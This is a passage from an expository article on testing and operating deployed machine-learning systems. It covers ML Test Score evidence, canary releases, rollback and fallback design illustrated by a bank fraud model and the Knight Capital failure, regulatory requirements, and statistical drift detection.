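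Breck and colleagues adjusted the bands using a number of Google systems, and found that the scores broadly agreed with what people already thought of those systems. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ML Test Scores with later failures. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the checklist as a way to measure how well a team has tested a system. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that the checklist measures reliability.

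Booking.com's experience comes closest to an outcome study. The company gives each system a quality score from 0 to 100, and these scores rose as it introduced the framework. Castelli and colleagues found that the business impact of old systems with low scores shrank steadily, while systems with high scores kept theirs. But teams with several machine-learning practitioners also had higher scores, so team skill could explain both the scores and the business impact. The scoring method also creates part of the relationship, because a system earns points for beating a simple alternative and for proving its value in an A/B test.

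Castelli and colleagues also describe a failure that better testing might have shortened. A model that recommended departure airports lost one of its data sources and fell back on suggesting the most popular airport. Three teams shared responsibility for the model, its data and its use. A later review found that gaps in ownership, testing and monitoring had delayed the discovery of the failure.

Other evidence comes from practitioners' opinions. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) describes an organisation that introduced systematic testing because many of its models were failing in integration and operation. Its developers and product owners now say that testing catches such failures earlier. In *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey with 313 respondents, six practices predicted how teams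 rated their software's quality, explaining about 90% of the variation in held-out answers. But the same people reported both the practices and the quality, so an optimistic respondent could have exaggerated both. The researchers say they have not shown that the perceived effects are real.

Research on software security shows that comparing scores with outcomes can easily mislead. The OpenSSF Scorecard automatically scores open-source projects on practices such as code review. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found more reported vulnerabilities in software with higher scores. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) studied about 147,000 JavaScript projects and found the opposite. They point out that the first study covered only 2,422 packages, compared current practices with vulnerabilities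 from a package's whole history, and did not account for a project's size or age. However, the Scorecard includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so part of the newer result may also come from how the score is calculated.

Even the larger study had conflicting results on how long projects keep using components with known vulnerabilities after a fix is available. One statistical method linked higher scores to shorter delays, while another, which compared similar projects, linked them to delays about 75 days longer. Code review was associated with more vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find more of them. The ML Test Score could show a similar effect, since a team with good monitoring will notice failures that other teams miss. A fair study would have to count failures independently of the team's own monitoring.

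In *ProdPilot*, Khalid, Asif and colleagues (2026) compared readiness rules with outcomes for ordinary web applications. They checked projects against 50 rules and then deployed 684 of them, of which 129 started and responded to a health check. Models that predicted success from the rule checks scored at most 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding whether the project could be built raised this to 0.91.

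A system can score highly and still have a fault that stops it from working at all. Five of the sample projects scored 99 or 100 out of 100 but couldn't be built because they lacked the page that the build starts from. In an early trial of the automatic repair tool, one project's score rose, but the project no longer started. These projects are web applications, and starting up is a much easier test than working reliably for a year.

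### Equal points and the lowest total

Breck and colleagues give every test the same number of points because teams have different priorities. They say any new test therefore raises the score, which is true of the group totals but not always of the final score, as the fraud team's two extra data tests showed.

Practitioners value some practices more than others. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems*, Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues (2023) asked 13 machine-learning practitioners at Booking.com to rate, from 0 to 4, how much each of 41 practices contributes to each aspect of quality. Documentation got a 4 for making a system understandable, while keeping versions of the data got a 0 for making it easy to deploy. They then rescaled the ratings so that one practice with a 4 counts as much as 24 practices with a 1. They also capped the total for each aspect, so further practices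 add nothing once a team has covered that aspect. The factor of 24 is a judgement, but the cap, unlike a simple count, accounts for the fact that the value of a new test depends on which tests the team already has.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculated how much overlap between tests can matter when a team decides which models to release. Suppose that only 10 of 1,010 candidate models are good, and that each test passes 95% of good models and 30% of bad ones. If the tests make their errors independently and a model has to pass eight of them, the expected numbers that pass are:

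good models: 10 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 6.6

bad models: 1,000 × 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.07

About 99% of the models that pass are then good. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the team needs many more tests to reach 99%. It needs 74 when the correlation between the underlying test scores is 0.3, and 5,182 when it is 0.5. By then the tests also reject more than nine out of ten good models.

Pollanen's figures come from assumed error rates and concern tests of a model, whereas many of the 28 tests concern a team's practices. But the 28 tests also overlap. For example, the check on live inputs uses the schema from the data group, and the alert on a model's age takes its limit from the staleness curve. Two points for closely related tests may therefore add less protection than two points for unrelated ones.

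The score is the lowest of the four group totals because all four groups are important, and a team shouldn't be able to make up for neglecting one of them. Breck and colleagues accept that this hides some of an individual's effort. It can also rank a team with fewer points higher. A team with totals of 7, 7, 7 and 3 has 24 points and a score of 3, while a team with 3.5 in every group has only 14 points but a score of 3.5. That ranking is reasonable when strength in one group can't offset weakness in another. For example, data tests won't reveal that a nightly job has stopped delivering new models. In other cases one group can compensate for another, as when a canary release catches a bad feature that the data tests missed.

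*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) also rates a system by its least mature component. It adapts a scale that NASA uses for space technology. The adapted scale runs from Level 0, for basic research, to Level 9, for deployment, with a review at each level. At Level 7, when engineers connect the model to existing production systems, the paper recommends a scorecard like the ML Test Score. Level 8 adds canary releases and shadow runs, and Level 9 adds monitoring of the deployed system. Any later change to a component sends that component back to Level 7 or lower. The paper illustrates the scale with projects in areas such as medical imaging, but doesn't compare them with similar projects that didn't use it.

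Booking.com uses both an average and a set of minimum requirements. Its quality score covers 25 attributes, and each has a gap of 0 (none), 1 (small) or 2 (large):

quality = 100 × (1 − sum of gaps ÷ 50)

A system whose only gap is monitoring would score 100 × (1 − 2 ÷ 50) = 96. But the company also has five maturity levels, each with its own requirements, and a system without monitoring can't get past level 2. A production system of moderate importance needs level 3, and a critical one needs level 5. A system is critical if, for example, it brings in more than 1% of yearly revenue or more than four teams or products depend on it. Using both a score and levels probably suits most companies better than a single score, because every improvement raises the score but a team still can't ignore monitoring.

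## Engineering experience: staged release, rollback and fallback

Two of the 28 tests, the canary release and the quick return to an earlier model, come from ordinary software engineering. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a handbook on running software services, new programs and configuration changes trigger most of the company's incidents. Releasing a change in stages limits how many customers it can harm before anyone notices a fault.

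### From the serving program to full release

Suppose the bank's new fraud model has passed offline evaluation. The team first checks that the live serving program can load it and score real inputs. Breck and colleagues recommend this test because modelling code often changes faster than serving code. The team can load the model on a server that receives no customer traffic, replay some recorded payments and compare the scores with those from the training environment. If the model doesn't load or the scores don't match, an automatic rule stops the release.

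The same server can then receive artificial traffic at the rate of the bank's busiest hour. The release also stops here if answers take longer than the roughly 100 milliseconds a payment allows. Artificial traffic imitates real traffic poorly when a system remembers earlier requests. It can also be dangerous, and Google gives the example of a billing system that starts charging real credit cards during a load test. The bank would have to disconnect the parts that block cards and text customers, which leaves those parts untested.

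In a shadow run, the new model scores a copy of every live payment, but the bank acts only on the old model's scores. The team compares errors, response times and the number of payments each model flags. Because both models score the same payments, investigators can also examine a sample of those on which the models disagree. If the old model flags 300 payments a day and the new one 900, the head of the fraud team should stop the release until somebody can explain the difference.

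A shadow run can still make the new model look faster than it would be alone. If both models share a cache (a store of recent results kept for reuse), the old model's request may fill it just before the new model needs the same result. A shadow run also cannot show how customers would respond to the new model's decisions, such as by retrying a refused payment or telephoning the bank, because the bank does not act on those decisions.

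The canary release is the first stage that affects customers. The team compares the new version's share of traffic with the rest, the control. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic, so the failure rate it adds to the whole service is:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

The small share limits the damage, but it also makes the fault harder to see. A dashboard for the whole service shows a 1% failure rate, which might look like an ordinary bad day. The team therefore has to measure each version separately.

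Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most for a canary, starting with problems users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is less suitable because it often changes without harming users, and engineers tend to ignore or disable a canary that keeps raising false alarms. An hourly error count is useless for a 30-minute canary because half of the hour it covers came before the release.

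The two groups can also affect each other. If the new fraud model overloads a shared database, both versions slow down, so comparing them shows little difference. Fixed limits, such as a maximum response time, detect this problem. A customer whose payment the new model declines might also try again and reach the old model, which then scores an unusual second attempt. Assigning each card, rather than each payment, to one version avoids most of this mixing.

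*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central Google service that makes such comparisons automatically. Depending on the result, the release may continue, be rolled back or wait for a person to decide. The bank could withdraw the model automatically if it crashes or responds slowly, and have an engineer judge an unexplained rise in flagged payments.

Most canary releases end before fraud labels arrive. If labels take 30 days, a canary that starts on March 1 has no accuracy figures until March 31. A one-day canary can reveal a crash, a wrong threshold or an empty feature, but it reveals little about missed fraud. A small canary also contains few fraud cases. Customers' behaviour may change during the comparison, so the model that performs better this week might not do so next month.

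If the canary looks healthy, the team widens it, perhaps from 1% of cards to 5%, 25% and 50%. Google suggests relying on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, while the canary is small, and adding noisier measures as it grows. At least one stage should include a busy period, since many performance faults appear only under heavy load. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, because with two the team may not know which change caused a problem.

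Some faults depend more on how long a release runs than on how much traffic it gets. If new serving code leaks 50 megabytes of memory an hour on servers with 4,000 megabytes to spare, the servers will run out after 80 hours, long after a one-hour canary has passed. During a soak period, the team holds the release at a fixed share of traffic for several days and watches for such slow changes. A bank that retrains every night can't soak each model for a week if it runs only one canary at a time. It could reserve the long soak for changes to code or features and give routinely retrained models a shorter canary.

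At full release, the new version takes all the traffic, but the old one should stay ready. In a blue/green deployment, the team keeps two complete copies of the system and switches traffic from one to the other. Switching back is quick, but the second copy doubles the resources needed. An all-at-once switch also leaves no control group, so if the bank switches on a Monday, it will be comparing Monday's payments with the weekend's. A named person should be able to refuse the switch. In the process Lavin and colleagues describe, the research lead reviews early work alone, and engineers and then product managers join the panel as the project matures. A final release decision probably needs all of these views.

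Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. CloudKitchens uses them for more than 80% of its service releases, according to Dauginis and Chen in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. Both companies are describing software releases in general. A canary can catch a program that crashes much more easily than a model that misses slightly more fraud.

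### What a model rollback has to restore

Breck and colleagues point out that a machine-learning team can roll back the learned model without rolling back the system's code. Loading yesterday's model file may not restore yesterday's behavior, because the file contains only the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and the bank's decisions also depend on several other things.

Suppose the old model used an alert threshold of 0.8, and the team lowered it to 0.6 because the new model gives lower scores. If the team then restores only the old weights, every payment that the old model scores between 0.6 and 0.8 becomes an alert. Investigators with time for 300 alerts might receive 1,500. Restoring only the weights can also cause errors if the new feature code computes a feature differently, or if a changed configuration sends the old model its features in the wrong order.

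Rolling back a language model also means restoring its prompt. Caches may keep supplying the withdrawn model's scores for hours, so the team can empty them or label every stored score with the version that produced it. The safest arrangement is to give the weights, feature code, configuration, thresholds and prompts a single version number and restore them together.

Restoring the whole set works only if the old version can still read the system's data. If the new version stores amounts in cents and the old one expects euros, then after a rollback the old version would read a €60 payment as €6,000. The team can avoid this by splitting the change into two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes euros, and the second starts writing cents. If the second release fails, the team can go back to the first, which can read everything the second wrote. The same precaution protects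 a canary release, during which both versions run at once and may share a database.

A rollback does not undo past decisions, so the bank can only offset any harm to customers with a new action, such as an apology or a refund. The logs also still contain the faulty model's decisions, and some labels are missing or wrong as a result. Any later model trained on those logs may have learned from the fault. If the team records the model version with every decision, it can find the affected examples, exclude them and retrain the later models.

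Automatic retraining can also undo a rollback if the next training run uses the same corrupted data. In the design by Sadeghian and colleagues, a rollback restores the old model, resets the drift detectors and pauses retraining. If the rollback followed data corruption, the pause lasts until the data recover or a long time limit expires. If it followed an ordinary loss of quality, the system can end the pause early in an emergency.

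A team has to keep several versions of a model and know which one last worked well, because the previous version may have the same fault as the current one. If corruption began a week ago, the last seven nightly models may all contain it, and the team would need to restore the one before them.

Breck and colleagues recommend practising rollback in normal conditions because operators will otherwise do it for the first time in an emergency. Practice shows whether the old model and its inputs still exist and how long the procedure takes. The bank could return 1% of cards to the previous version once a month and run the same comparisons as in a canary release.

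### Knight Capital

A failed release led to the trading firm Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012. The fault was in Knight's order router, the program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

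The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

In 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a retail investor programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and no second person checked the work.

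This was a staged release of a kind, but the exchange's programme didn't open until August 1, so the new code presumably processed no real orders of the relevant type during the earlier stages. The first warnings came that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

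When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and a $3.15 billion short position.

Knight's staff could see the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't raise automatic alerts or show the limits. The account collecting the trades had a limit of $2 million, which Knight hadn't connected to anything that could stop the router. While the router was still sending orders, staff tried removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders kept arriving, and without the new code, those servers ran Power Peg too.

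Removing the latest change is usually a sensible response, and it's easy to see why the staff tried it. It failed because the result depended on both the code and the flag:

| Code on the server | Orders with the flag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | No | Normal trading, as before August 1 |
| New | Yes | Normal trading on seven servers |
| Old | Yes | Uncontrolled orders |

To return to the first row, Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders as well as restore the old code. It restored only the code, which moved seven healthy servers from the second row to the third. With separate figures for each server, the staff might have found the faulty eighth one, but the quickest way to limit the loss was to disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to do that.

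The SEC also found that a second check of the installation could have prevented the failure, and that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Making that comparison would not have required knowing about Power Peg. In a press release, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

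### Choosing a fallback

Knight's case also shows why a team needs more than one possible response. If the previous version is unsafe too, something else has to take its place. For the fraud model, the main choices are:

| Fallback | Trigger | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | The new model fails in a canary or in full use | The bank loses the new model's improvements | It has the same fault, or its inputs no longer exist |
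| Simpler model | The main model is too slow or lacks an input | It catches less fraud | It needs the same missing input, or nobody has retrained it |
| Fixed rule | No model can answer in time | It treats very different payments alike | Fraudsters learn the rule |
| Cached answer | The model is briefly unreachable | It ignores recent events | A thief stole the card after the model scored it |
| Abstention | The payment is unusual or the score is uncertain | Someone or something else must decide | The model is wrong but confident, so it doesn't abstain |
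| Human decision | The stakes are high, or the model abstains | It is slow and expensive | Too many cases arrive, or reviewers approve them without looking |
| Shutdown | Continuing could do serious harm, and no alternative is safe | Customers lose the service | Nobody has the authority to stop it, or stopping is itself harmful |

Investigators' capacity limits the choice of fallback. If the bank handles 40,000 payments an hour and its investigators can check 300 a day, they can review the few payments on which a working model abstains, but they can't replace the model during a complete outage. The bank needs an automatic fallback for that.

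The bank also has to decide whether to approve or refuse payments by default during an outage. If it handles 40,000 payments an hour and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, approving everything for an hour lets through about 40 frauds, while refusing everything turns away about 39,960 genuine payments. At an average of €200 per fraud, approving everything costs about €8,000, which is probably much less than the cost of turning away that many honest customers. This assumes that fraud stays at its usual level, but criminals who notice the outage will send more payments, so the bank might approve small payments and refuse large ones. For a system that controls a dangerous machine, stopping may be the better default.

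Fallbacks can form a chain, for instance from the main model to a simpler one and then to a fixed rule. The chain adds little protection if every link depends on the same data. If customers' purchase history is unavailable, a simpler model that needs it will fail along with the main model, but a fixed limit on the amount of a single payment will still work. The team should test each link by occasionally using it on a small share of traffic.

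A fallback that works can also hide the original fault, as with Booking.com's airport model. Each switch to a fallback should therefore raise an alert, and the team should track how many decisions the fallback makes. If the bank returns to the main model after a single fast answer, the system may keep switching between the two. Requiring ten minutes of normal operation first would make this less likely.

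### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

In most of these arrangements, the bank switches over after noticing a failure. The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, is designed to switch over before a failure becomes dangerous. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of a simple one and gains the features of the other. The simple algorithm is usually slower or less capable, but engineers can verify it.

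*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast, complicated one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A timer limits its running time, and a short check tests whether its output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead. The result is always correctly sorted because the system never uses the fast program's output unchecked.

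Control systems often can't check answers this way, since nobody can say in advance which command to an aircraft is the correct one. Simplex checks the consequences instead. Let x be the aircraft's present state (its speed, height and so on), u the complex controller's command, and f(x, u) the state that would follow. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft stable. The system applies this rule:

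if f(x, u) is in R, carry out u; otherwise, use the simple controller

If the aircraft starts in R, an accepted command keeps it there. If the system rejects the command, the simple controller takes over from a state it can handle and keeps the aircraft in R. The aircraft therefore never leaves R, whatever the complex controller commands, provided that the next state is predicted correctly and R is known. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller must act in time and work correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for.

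The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which engineers had known for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle. The complex component can even be a person. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery and must stay safe even if they press the button too often.

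Simplex is harder to apply to fraud detection. When a payment arrives, nobody can check whether its score is right, and no set R describes the states from which the bank can recover after missing fraud. But the bank can limit the consequences with a simple check. For example, a small, separate program could stop the model from blocking more than 500 cards an hour and pass further cases to the fixed rules. This would limit a sudden failure like Knight's, but the model could still wrongly block up to 500 cards an hour or miss fraud.

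### What official texts require

Under official guidance, organisations should be prepared to withdraw AI systems, but they can mostly choose how. The main US document is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 and is now revising. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes to aim for, including having mechanisms, with clearly assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Knight's lack of guidance on disconnecting its router is an example of the gap this outcome is meant to close.

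Other outcomes cover monitoring in production, recovery from previously unknown risks and plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. NIST also asks organisations to consider non-AI alternatives and to show that a system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond its knowledge limits. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by a US privacy group, lists setting protocols and metrics for the decision to deactivate a system among NIST's suggested actions. A bank still has to choose the thresholds, such as how many wrongly blocked cards justify withdrawing a model.

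The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has a newer framework for US bank examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. It includes a bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures while critical business processes continue. The OCC bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of failure, not on the technology's sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The bank's predictive fraud model falls under separate guidance on model risk.

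The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. Neither article requires a canary release or sets a time limit for rollback. The high-risk category includes credit scoring but excludes fraud detection, so these requirements would apply to the bank's lending model but not its fraud model.

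The duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

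## Statistical theory: what monitoring can and cannot detect

A rollback or fallback helps only if a person or program notices the fault. A monitor that compares new data with old runs a statistical test. The test assumes a null hypothesis, usually that nothing has changed, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a significance level the team has chosen, such as 0.05 or 0.001. When nothing has changed, that level is also the share of tests that give a false alarm. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has happened. With a fixed amount of data, a lower significance level reduces both false alarms and power.

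### Comparing inputs

Inputs are the easiest thing to test because the team has them immediately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature in two samples, such as the amounts of the training payments and of last week's payments. For any amount x, let F₁(x) be the share of training payments of x or less, and F₂(x) the same share for last week. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

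Suppose 60% of training payments were for €50 or less, but only 52% of last week's were, and the gap is no larger at any other amount. Then D = 0.08. Whether that is significant depends on the sample sizes, N and M. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, give the standard formula:

p ≈ 2(e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …), where λ = D × √(NM ÷ (N + M))

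With 200 payments in each sample, p is about 0.54, so chance would often produce such a gap. With 2,000 in each, p is about 0.000006.

The test assumes that observations are independent, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. One customer's payments on a shopping trip aren't independent, so the true false-alarm rate is probably higher than the chosen level. The test also covers only one feature at a time. If younger customers used to make the small payments and older customers the large ones, and the two groups swap, the overall distributions of age and amount stay the same, so testing each one separately doesn't detect the change.

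Large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million payments in each sample, a gap of only 0.003 gives a p-value of about 0.0002, although a change that small is unlikely to matter. Eck and colleagues had this problem with IBM models that forecast retailers' sales. They hoped drift in the features or predictions would warn them when forecasts got worse. Both drifted significantly, but forecast accuracy stayed about the same.

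A measure of the size of a change avoids some of these alarms. The population stability index adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) over ranges of a feature. With just two ranges, above and below €50, the example gives:

(0.52 − 0.60) × ln(0.52 ÷ 0.60) + (0.48 − 0.40) × ln(0.48 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.026

This is far below 0.2, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes as a common industry threshold, and it doesn't rise as the samples grow. But the index doesn't measure harm either. A large shift is harmless if the model barely uses the feature or is just as accurate on the payments that have become more common.

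### Watching the error rate

If labels are available, the team can test for errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) does this after every labelled prediction. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) sets out its rule. Let pᵢ be the share of the first i predictions that were wrong. Its standard deviation, which describes how much the share varies by chance, is:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ i)

The method stores the values from the point when the error rate was lowest, p_min and s_min, and compares later values with them:

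warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

At the warning level, the system starts collecting data for a new model. At the drift level, it replaces the old one.

Suppose a model has made 2% errors over its first 10,000 labelled predictions, so s_min is 0.0014 and the drift level is 2.42%. If the error rate doubles to 4%, DDM needs about 1,600 more labelled predictions to signal drift. If the same change comes after a million predictions, it needs about 14,000, because the new errors are averaged with a much longer record of low error. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes this loss of sensitivity over long periods. DDM also assumes that each label arrives right after the prediction, and that errors are independent and have a constant probability until the drift begins.

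ADWIN (adaptive windowing) deals with the long memory. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at various points, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If they differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it discards the older part. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes how the window grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change. Because the length adapts, the team doesn't have to choose in advance between a long window, which gives a precise average, and a short one, which contains only recent behaviour.

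ADWIN's threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values within a fixed range is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality covers the worst case, so ADWIN needs fairly strong evidence before it cuts the window. A team can also apply ADWIN to a quantity that needs no labels, such as the share of payments the model flags, but it then detects changes in that share, not in the error rate.

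Whether any such method raises an alarm depends on which data it compares. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give the example of a feature whose average rises steadily from 0 to about 10. A detector that cuts the window in half compares two averages only about 5 apart, and neither describes the data at the start or the end. They also point out that the timing of drift in real data is usually unknown, so a team often can't check whether an alarm was right.

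### A change that no test on inputs can find

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 small online payments at night in March, of which 10 are fraudulent. In April it again handles 10,000, with the same mix of amounts, shops and all other features, but 500 are fraudulent. Thieves have learned to imitate the regular night-time customers, and a similar number of those customers have stopped buying at night. P(X), the distribution of the features, is the same in both months. P(Y|X), the probability of fraud given the features, has risen from 0.1% to 5% for these payments.

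No test on the inputs can notice this, however clever it is. A test is a rule that turns a set of inputs into "alarm" or "no alarm". If the inputs have the same distribution in both months, the rule's results do too:

P(alarm in April) = P(alarm in March) = false-alarm rate

At a significance level of 0.001, the test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm in April, the same as if fraud had not increased. More data doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same input distribution. Monitoring the model's scores, its confidence, or disagreements between several fixed models doesn't help either, because these are all computed from the inputs.

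Solozobov's test on card transactions gave this result, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports the same for 1.37 million loans. When only P(Y|X) changed, four monitors of features, scores and confidence showed exactly zero change, because none of them used the labels. These tests confirm the argument but can't show how often such drift happens in practice.

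Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a related limit for classifiers that return a set of plausible answers, which must include the right one often enough for every class. The limit holds even with complete knowledge of the old data and unlimited new inputs, but no new labels. Their proof constructs two possible worlds with identical old data and identical new inputs but different new labels, so that one world needs larger sets than the other. A method without new labels can't distinguish the two worlds, so to be reliable in both, it must return needlessly large sets in one of them.

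Labels solve the problem, but high precision requires many of them. Finding the right cut-off for each of K classes to within ε requires a number of labels per class proportional to log K ÷ ε², so halving the permitted error takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues stress that their limit applies when any change is possible. If a team has good reason to think that only P(X) has changed, unlabelled data can be enough.

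*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors without labels rely on P(X) and P(Y|X) changing together, which they often do. For example, a new kind of fraud might bring a burst of payments to one shop. But this assumption is less reliable for fraud because, as Solozobov notes, attackers can change their methods while keeping the inputs looking normal.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

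A drift alarm doesn't measure a model's current accuracy. Several methods try to estimate it from unlabelled data, and each relies on an assumption in place of labels.

The simplest methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes three of them. Average confidence takes the mean, so if the model is 99%, 95%, 90% and 60% confident in four answers, the estimated accuracy is 86%. Difference of confidence uses the change in confidence between the old and new data. Average threshold confidence uses labelled data to set a cut-off. If the model was 90% accurate on that data, the cut-off is the confidence that 90% of its answers exceeded. If 84% of this week's answers exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

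All three assume that the relationship between confidence and accuracy hasn't changed. In the night-time example, the model is as confident in April as in March, so the estimates don't change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects and combines several confidence measures, and recommends it as an aid to safe deployment that can't guarantee it by itself.

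Importance weighting estimates a model's current accuracy from old labelled data by giving more weight to cases that have become more common. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on online payments and 98% accurate on shop payments. When online payments are 20% of the total, its accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 98% = 96.4%. If they rise to 50%, the estimate falls to 94%. This estimate is correct if P(Y|X) is unchanged, so that the model is still 90% and 98% accurate on the two types.

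Optimal transport makes nearly the opposite assumption. It matches each new case with an old labelled one and gives the new case that label, assuming that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not. This assumption suits a fault in the data pipeline.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much the choice matters. Their model predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one test, users really did become less active. In another, a simulated pipeline fault set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The average errors were:

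| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting fails on the pipeline fault because it treats users whose data was erased like people who actually stopped listening, who are much more likely to leave. When both changes happened, assuming the F1 score had not changed was more accurate than either method. Leest and colleagues propose recording what happens inside the pipeline, such as which table joins fail, and reproducing those faults on old labelled data along with the changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates, but the tests used simulated faults.

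Other methods aim to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. One is D3M, from *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025). It trains a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions, all plausible given the training data. It then takes many samples of familiar data and records, for each sample, how much the main model's predictions differ from those of the version that disagrees with it most. In service, it raises an alarm if this disagreement on a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values.

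The versions should agree where the training data determines the answer and disagree on unfamiliar cases, where the model is more likely to be wrong. D3M can therefore ignore a shift towards different but easy cases. The proof that it detects harmful shifts depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Because D3M monitors only inputs, it would also miss the night-time fraud.

A small number of labels removes much of the need for assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many produced by another model. In its basic form, the estimate is:

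error rate = machine-label error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − machine-label error rate) on labelled cases

Suppose machine labels give an error rate of 3% on 10,000 payments. On another 200 payments that people have checked, the machine labels give 2%, but the true rate is 5%. Adding this difference corrects the estimate to 3% + (5% − 2%) = 6%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are bad, but bad labels make it noisier. The monitor raises an alarm only when a cautious lower estimate of the current error exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the original error by more than a set tolerance. The team chooses the largest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.

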